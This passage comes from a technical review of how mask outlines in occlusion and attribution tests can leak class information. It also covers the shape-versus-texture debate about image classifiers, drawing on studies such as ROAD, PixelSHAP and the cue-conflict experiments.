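If the mask's shape reveals the class, accuracy stays high whichever pixels are removed first. This lowers a method's score when the most important pixels are removed first and raises it when the least important are. Rong and colleagues found this pattern for Integrated Gradients plus SmoothGrad, whose masks alone were enough to predict the class with almost 80% accuracy. When they filled the removed pixels with a constant value and retrained the classifier, the method ranked last of four related methods with the most important pixels removed first,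 and best with the least important removed first. With their noisy linear fill, which makes the mask harder to detect, it ranked best in both tests.

They measured agreement over all eight attribution methods with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-10 with retraining, it rose from −0.01 to 0.61. Their appendix adds results for GAIN, the generative fill, and for Food-101, a set of larger photographs of dishes:

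| Test | Constant fill | Noisy linear fill | GAIN fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retrained classifier | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, frozen classifier | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Food-101, retrained classifier | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Food-101, frozen classifier | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |

Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may account for much of the disagreement. The first row and the reversal for SmoothGrad support this. However, GAIN hid the mask better than the linear fill, so it should have produced the most agreement. It did not on CIFAR-10, possibly because it adds artefacts when most of the pixels are missing. On Food-101, the linear fill made agreement worse for the frozen classifier. Rong and colleagues point out that the accuracy curves there are close together, so small differences can reorder the methods.

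With a frozen classifier, the linear fill could also help because it looks less strange than a constant colour, so the rise from 0.01 to 0.58 is weaker evidence about leakage than the rise with retraining. Two tests can also agree on a wrong ranking, and they may have good reason to disagree if one method is better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

The linear fill also made the rankings from the frozen and retrained classifiers agree more closely. The correlation between them rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least important were removed first. Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was unnecessary and named their test ROAD (Remove and Debias). It took less than 1% of the computing time that retraining required. Researchers still use ROAD to remedy leakage, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients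 for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026). But according to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, the results of such tests, including ROAD, still vary a great deal between models, datasets and even training epochs.

### Outlines and boxes in PixelSHAP

Goldshmidt's PixelSHAP applies Shapley values to whole objects, so an object's silhouette can affect its score. Because PixelSHAP explains vision–language models, which generate text instead of class probabilities, it converts the answers to the original and masked images into numerical vectors and measures how similar they are.

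Goldshmidt compared object masks, boxes and a hybrid that covers the object's box but leaves other objects inside it visible. For the test, GPT-4o wrote a question about each photograph and named the object someone would need to look at to answer it. Top-1 recall is the share of questions for which PixelSHAP ranked that object first. The output change is the fall in similarity, in points, when the top-ranked object is masked.

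| Model | Recall, object mask | Recall, box | Recall, hybrid | Change, object mask | Change, box | Change, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 53.2% | 60.6% | 24.8 | 30.3 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6% | 58.1% | 67.5% | 22.7 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 49.3% | 43.9% | 49.8% | 20.7 | 24.0 | 21.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2 11B | 49.8% | 50.8% | 52.7% | 22.7 | 25.9 | 25.8 |

Boxes changed the output most for every model, but for three of the four they were the least accurate at identifying the right object. A box hides more of the picture, often including parts of other objects, and hiding those parts may change the answer. The size of the change is a poor measure of relevance. A simple baseline that always chose the largest object changed the output by 23.7 points, nearly matching GPT-4o's figure with object masks, but it chose the right object only 22.7% of the time.

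Boxes did not beat object masks, which suggests that recognisable silhouettes are not the only problem. The hybrid's higher recall fits Goldshmidt's explanation that object masks reveal the object's shape and boxes hide neighbouring content. But the hybrid also hides background that an object mask leaves visible, and this could instead explain its lead over object masks. For LLaVA, that lead is only half a point, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points if the two figures are independent.

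LLaMA-3.2 was an exception to the general pattern. Boxes ranked the right object first slightly more often than object masks did, and placed it in the top two clearly more often (75.4% against 72.0%). The hybrid placed it in the top two least often (70.0%), and its top-ranked region overlapped least with the right object.

Recall is an imperfect measure here for the same reason as overlap in the LIME comparison. The object counted as correct is the one GPT-4o labeled necessary, but another model might have based its answer on something else in the picture. A text generator can also mention the black patch itself, which changes the answer without showing that the hidden object mattered.

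### Asking whether the hidden object is there

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, compared black object masks with black boxes more directly. They asked seven vision–language models yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs, before and after hiding those objects. On POPE, a benchmark for whether models report objects that aren't there, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" for 96% of the intact photographs, 90% with object masks and 74% with boxes. An occlusion score based on this drop would be 6 points with object masks and 22 with boxes, for the same objects.

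Boxes produced fewer "yes" answers than object masks for all seven models on all three benchmarks. The difference ranged from 10 to 31 points on POPE but only from 3 to 7 on A-OKVQA, whose questions call for outside knowledge. Lan and colleagues attribute the difference to the context around the object, although they also mention that a box removes the silhouette. Their comparison changes both context and silhouette, so it can't separate their effects.

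In another test, an image generator replaced the object with an unrelated one, which removed the silhouette but kept the surroundings. Qwen3-VL-32B then said "yes" only 35% of the time, so the surroundings alone may not explain the 90% with object masks. But a visible replacement is evidence that the original object is gone, whereas a black patch leaves open the possibility that it is still underneath, so a model could answer "yes" to the patch without recognising the outline.

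### Removing the hole as well as the object

In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) removed objects from 307 scenes and measured how much the descriptions changed. They inpainted the objects to avoid visible outlines, so the study doesn't test what an outline contributes. For the 19 models they tested, the change depended more on the object's size than it did for people. The result held with a different inpainting model, and changes outside the mask didn't explain it. So even without a visible outline, a larger score for a larger object can reflect what the model responds to. This interpretation doesn't extend to a box that is larger than its object, because the extra area belongs to something else.

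Random variation between runs can also change how objects rank. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) inpainted objects in 210 street scenes and measured how far a driving model's planned path moved. Across three runs with different random seeds, only 5.7% of the objects kept the same rank, and 39.7% of those in the top three stayed there. When a model's output varies this much, a researcher who sees two objects swap ranks after a change of mask needs to repeat the runs with each mask several times before attributing the swap to the mask's outline.

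Inpainting needs a control because the editing alone may change a model's answers. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a "no-op reconstruction", which edits the image without removing the object. Evidence of the object that remains after its removal is harder to detect automatically. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) discards images in which something still identifies the removed object, such as the red glare of a car's taillights.

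## Whether using a mask's outline means relying on object shape

If a classifier still outputs "sunglasses" for a black hole shaped like sunglasses, it is tempting to conclude that it recognises sunglasses by their shape. That conclusion runs together three claims:

1. The masks contain information about the class.
2. The classifier uses a mask's outline when the object is hidden.
3. The classifier depends on the object's shape when the object is visible.

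The first claim is about the masks alone. It can be tested with a mask-only classifier and is often true. Mottaghi, Fidler and colleagues (2014), in *Human-Machine CRFs for Identifying Bottlenecks in Holistic Scene Understanding*, found that people could name an object's category 60% of the time from only an average of many object masks. The accuracy gap is meant to provide evidence for the second claim. The third claim, that the classifier relies on shape, concerns ordinary photographs, where nothing is hidden.

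### Why one claim doesn't imply the next

Masks can contain information that a classifier doesn't use. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* gives an example with VGG-19, which recognised 20 of 40 black silhouettes. When the researchers drew only the outlines of the same silhouettes as thin lines, it recognised 3 of 40. The outlines contained the same information about shape, and people recognise such drawings easily.

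A classifier can also use an object's outline when the object is hidden but not depend on its shape when the object is visible. For example, a classifier could give "leopard" a score of 10T + 2S, where T is 1 if a leopard's spots are visible and S is 1 if its outline is. It could score "elephant" in the same way and output the class with the highest score if that score is at least 1.

| Image | Score for "leopard" | Output |
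|---|---|---|
| Ordinary leopard | 12 | Leopard |
| Black hole with a leopard's outline | 2 | Leopard |
| Black hole with a meaningless outline | 0 | Neither |
| Spots visible, outline scrambled | 10 | Leopard |
| Leopard's outline filled with elephant skin | 2 (10 for "elephant") | Elephant |

Changing the outline of the hole changes the output, so the second claim is true. But the classifier uses the outline only when the texture is gone. As long as the spots are visible, scrambling the outline doesn't change the output.

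VGG-19 behaved a little like this. The researchers filled the same 40 silhouettes with the texture of another object, giving a teapot the surface of a golf ball, for example. The number of images for which the network's top five answers included the object with that shape fell from 20 to 8. The drop doesn't show how much shape contributes when the texture fits the object, because a golf ball's surface is also evidence for "golf ball".

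A classifier can also rely on shape but fail to recognise an object from a hole with the same outline, so a missing mask-shape effect is weak evidence against shape reliance. One possible reason for the failure is that the fill is unfamiliar. VGG-19 recognised far fewer silhouettes in white than in black, so a classifier might not recognise an outline filled with flat grey even if it relies heavily on that outline in a photograph. Another possible reason is that a hole preserves only the outer contour. A classifier might recognise a clock by the arrangement of its hands and numerals, which is a matter of shape, and get nothing useful from a grey disc.

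### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of the third claim in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first tried silhouettes, on which convolutional networks did much worse than people. But these networks do badly on many kinds of image that differ from their training data, so the result was inconclusive.

They then used style transfer, which redraws one image with the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks assigned each image to one of 16 categories. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks' answers mostly matched the texture, and matched the shape 17.2% of the time for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9%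 for AlexNet.

Geirhos and colleagues reversed this by training a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which the styles of randomly chosen paintings replaced the original textures. The network's share of shape answers was 81%.

The test measures which cue determines a network's answer when shape and texture disagree, but in an ordinary photograph they agree. The imaginary leopard classifier can identify a leopard from either cue, yet its answer would follow texture every time in this test. The results therefore do not show that ordinary convolutional networks recognise objects by texture, although many researchers took them to mean this for several years.

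Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object, so the texture class takes up more of the image. It also copies pieces of contour along with the texture. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased their answers towards shape.

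Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked people to name both cues in these images. People named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. Kim and colleagues also object to scoring networks with a ratio, because a network that matches the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that matches them in 80% and 20%. Low match rates do occur in practice. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, the top answer matched the shape in only 4% of images on average and the texture in 21%. About three quarters matched neither.

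### Local contours and whole shapes

"Shape" can mean the arrangement of a whole object or the curve of one small part. In the silhouette study, researchers tried to separate the two. VGG-19 performed well when they rearranged the parts of six silhouettes. When they kept the overall shape of the same six silhouettes but gave them jagged, saw-toothed edges, VGG-19 got none of them right, while people who saw the images for one second still named 92%.

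The wrong answers included poodles and curly-coated retrievers, presumably because a jagged edge looks like curly fur. So a contour can also be evidence of texture, which makes shape and texture harder to separate than the experiments suggest.

Jagged edges may also be harder for a network simply because they are unusual. But if a classifier responds only to local pieces of contour, it would be too strong to say that it relies on the shape of sunglasses, even when describing how it responds to a sunglasses-shaped hole.

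The researchers also describe a "latency problem", in which a network may have learned to represent shape, but other cues may outweigh it in most images. Showing that texture can change the network's answer therefore doesn't show that the network lacks shape information.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues changed the question from which cue wins to how much accuracy falls when one cue is degraded. This is much closer to the third claim. They used 800 photographs in 16 categories and altered each in four ways:

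- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the patches.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose patches are about 37 pixels wide.
- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

The table shows how accurate people and some of the 12 networks tested were, as a percentage of their accuracy on the intact photographs. CLIP ViT is a vision transformer trained on pairs of images and captions.

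| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

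The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy without fine texture but lost nearly three quarters of it when the small patches changed places. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and aren't inherently biased towards texture. They suggest that what looked like a preference for texture in the older conflict experiment may have been this reliance on local shape. Modern training greatly reduced the reliance in ResNet-50, but EfficientNet still had it.

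This corrects the older view, but the size of the contrast between shape and texture is less certain. The alterations weren't equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' own image measurements, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the shape signal, while a nearly identical setting of the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture signal. This could explain some of the difference between 27.6% and 79.5%. The number of classes also matters. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where a network has to tell similar dog breeds apart, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24% with disrupted local shape.

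Shuffling also creates a grid of false edges, the same kind of problem that black squares cause in occlusion tests. To test the effect of these edges, Burgert and colleagues copied only the grid lines from a shuffled image onto the intact one. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's score to 0.540, and full shuffling reduced it to 0.069, so the lines could account for about half of the loss. For ConvNeXtV2, the scores were 0.911 and 0.347, so the lines could account for a much smaller share.

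Removing one cue at a time also may not reveal reliance on cues that can substitute for each other. The imaginary leopard classifier would pass all of these tests, because either cue alone is enough. Burgert and colleagues therefore also removed cues in pairs, using networks pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture and very low with only colour.

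### Recognising a cue on its own

Kim and colleagues propose another replacement for the conflict test. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries, with 300 images of each. They reduced the images of the shape classes to white contours on black, and those of the texture classes to rearranged patches from inside the object. A network's score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the rank it gives the correct class, so ranking the correct class second scores 0.5 and ranking it hundredth scores 0.01.

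By this measure, texture made up 0.49 of an ordinary ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 in the conflict test. Among 32 ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have higher scores for both cues.

Kim and colleagues criticise Burgert and colleagues' measure because it didn't show a greater preference for shape after training meant to encourage it. That objection assumes the training worked, which is part of what such a measure should test.

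The new test has a more basic limitation for this question. Each image contains only one cue, from a class chosen because that cue identifies it well. A high shape score, which the leopard classifier would also get, shows that a network can recognise contours when no other cue is available. This is closer to the second claim than to the third.

### Outlines found by search

*Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* tests how far a bare outline can go. It describes a closed curve as a sum of rotating terms,

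F(t) = Σ cₖeⁱᵏᵗ, for k from −K to K,

where the real and imaginary parts of F(t) are the horizontal and vertical positions of a point on the curve, and t runs from 0 to 2π. With K = 1 the curve is an ellipse, and larger values of K allow more detail. The procedure fills the curve with a light shade on a black background and gives the image to a classifier. It then repeatedly adjusts the numbers cₖ to raise the probability of a chosen class.

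For "ice bear", the probability rose from 1.14% with K = 5 to 98.86% with K = 25. The researchers repeated the search for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on seven networks, five convolutional and two transformers. With K above 20, most of the networks ranked the chosen class first for more than 96% of the shapes, and one of the transformers did so for about 90%.

So for nearly every class, some outline is enough to produce the label without the object's colour or texture. This makes it harder to argue that these networks ignore contours, and it shows that a mask's outline could leak the label for almost any class.

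This doesn't extend to ordinary silhouettes. The search nearly always succeeded for networks including VGG-16, but the closely related VGG-19 recognised few of the white silhouettes on black.

A successful outline doesn't have to resemble the object either. The one for "tench" looks like a fish, but the one for "golden retriever", which got 81.52%, is more abstract. Jagged edges led VGG-19 to predict "poodle", so some of the detail in such an outline may work by imitating fur. The images contain no other cue, so the experiment can't show how much shape matters when the dog's real coat is visible.

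The masking problem also arose in another of the study's experiments, in which the researchers searched for the smallest region of a photograph that still gave the right class when everything outside it was set to black. With K = 8, the region's outline sometimes had thin tails extending into irrelevant background. The researchers warn that the meaning of the outline itself could be interfering with the explanation, and they recommend K = 6.

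In a further experiment, white patches shaped like a rectangle, an ellipse, a triangle or a star left an object detector at least 93.2% confident that a partly covered person was there. A patch of similar area with an optimised outline reduced this to 15.9%. The outline clearly mattered, but this doesn't show that the detector normally uses such outlines to find people.

### Evidence that would support shape reliance

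A mask-shape effect can help support the claim that a classifier relies on object shape if the same classifier also depends on shape when objects of the same classes are visible. The table shows how the results might combine. "Disrupted" means that one cue is altered while the other is kept as intact as possible, with a control for false edges like the grid lines above.

| Outline helps when the object is hidden | Visible shape disrupted | Visible texture disrupted | Most likely explanation |
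|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Large loss | Small loss | The classifier relies on shape, including the outer contour |
| Yes | Small loss | Large loss | It relies on texture and falls back on the outline |
| Yes | Small loss | Small loss | Either cue is enough |
| No | Large loss | Small loss | It relies on shape, but inner contours matter more or the fill gets in the way |

Only the first row supports inferring that a classifier relies on object shape because it can recognize the object from the outline of a hole. Even then, shuffling patches disrupts contours inside the object as well as its outline, so the two results could depend on different parts of the shape. A more direct test would damage the same piece of contour in the intact photograph and in the masked one. For example, one could make the lower edge of the sunglasses jagged, leaving the lenses and the face unchanged, and then do the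 same to the edge of the black hole. If both changes lowered the probability of "sunglasses", and equally jagged edges elsewhere in the picture did not, that would be good evidence that the classifier uses this contour whether or not the object is hidden.

The results can also differ between classes. Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50 depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of ImageNet classes, but they list "sunglass" among the classes with unusually strong reliance on colour. Sunglasses are also one of the clearest examples of a revealing mask in Balasubramanian and Feizi's results, where the black fill resembled the object. Both findings would make sense if a ResNet-50 recognised sunglasses largely as something dark in roughly the right place. However, ImageNet has another, almost identical class called "sunglasses", so removing colour may only have switched the network from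 one label to the other.

The features a network relies on also depend on the kind of image. ResNet-50s that Burgert and colleagues trained on medical images depended more on colour, while those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. A black patch shaped like a lake might still lead a network of the second kind to classify the image as "lake", even if it normally recognises lakes by the surface of the water.
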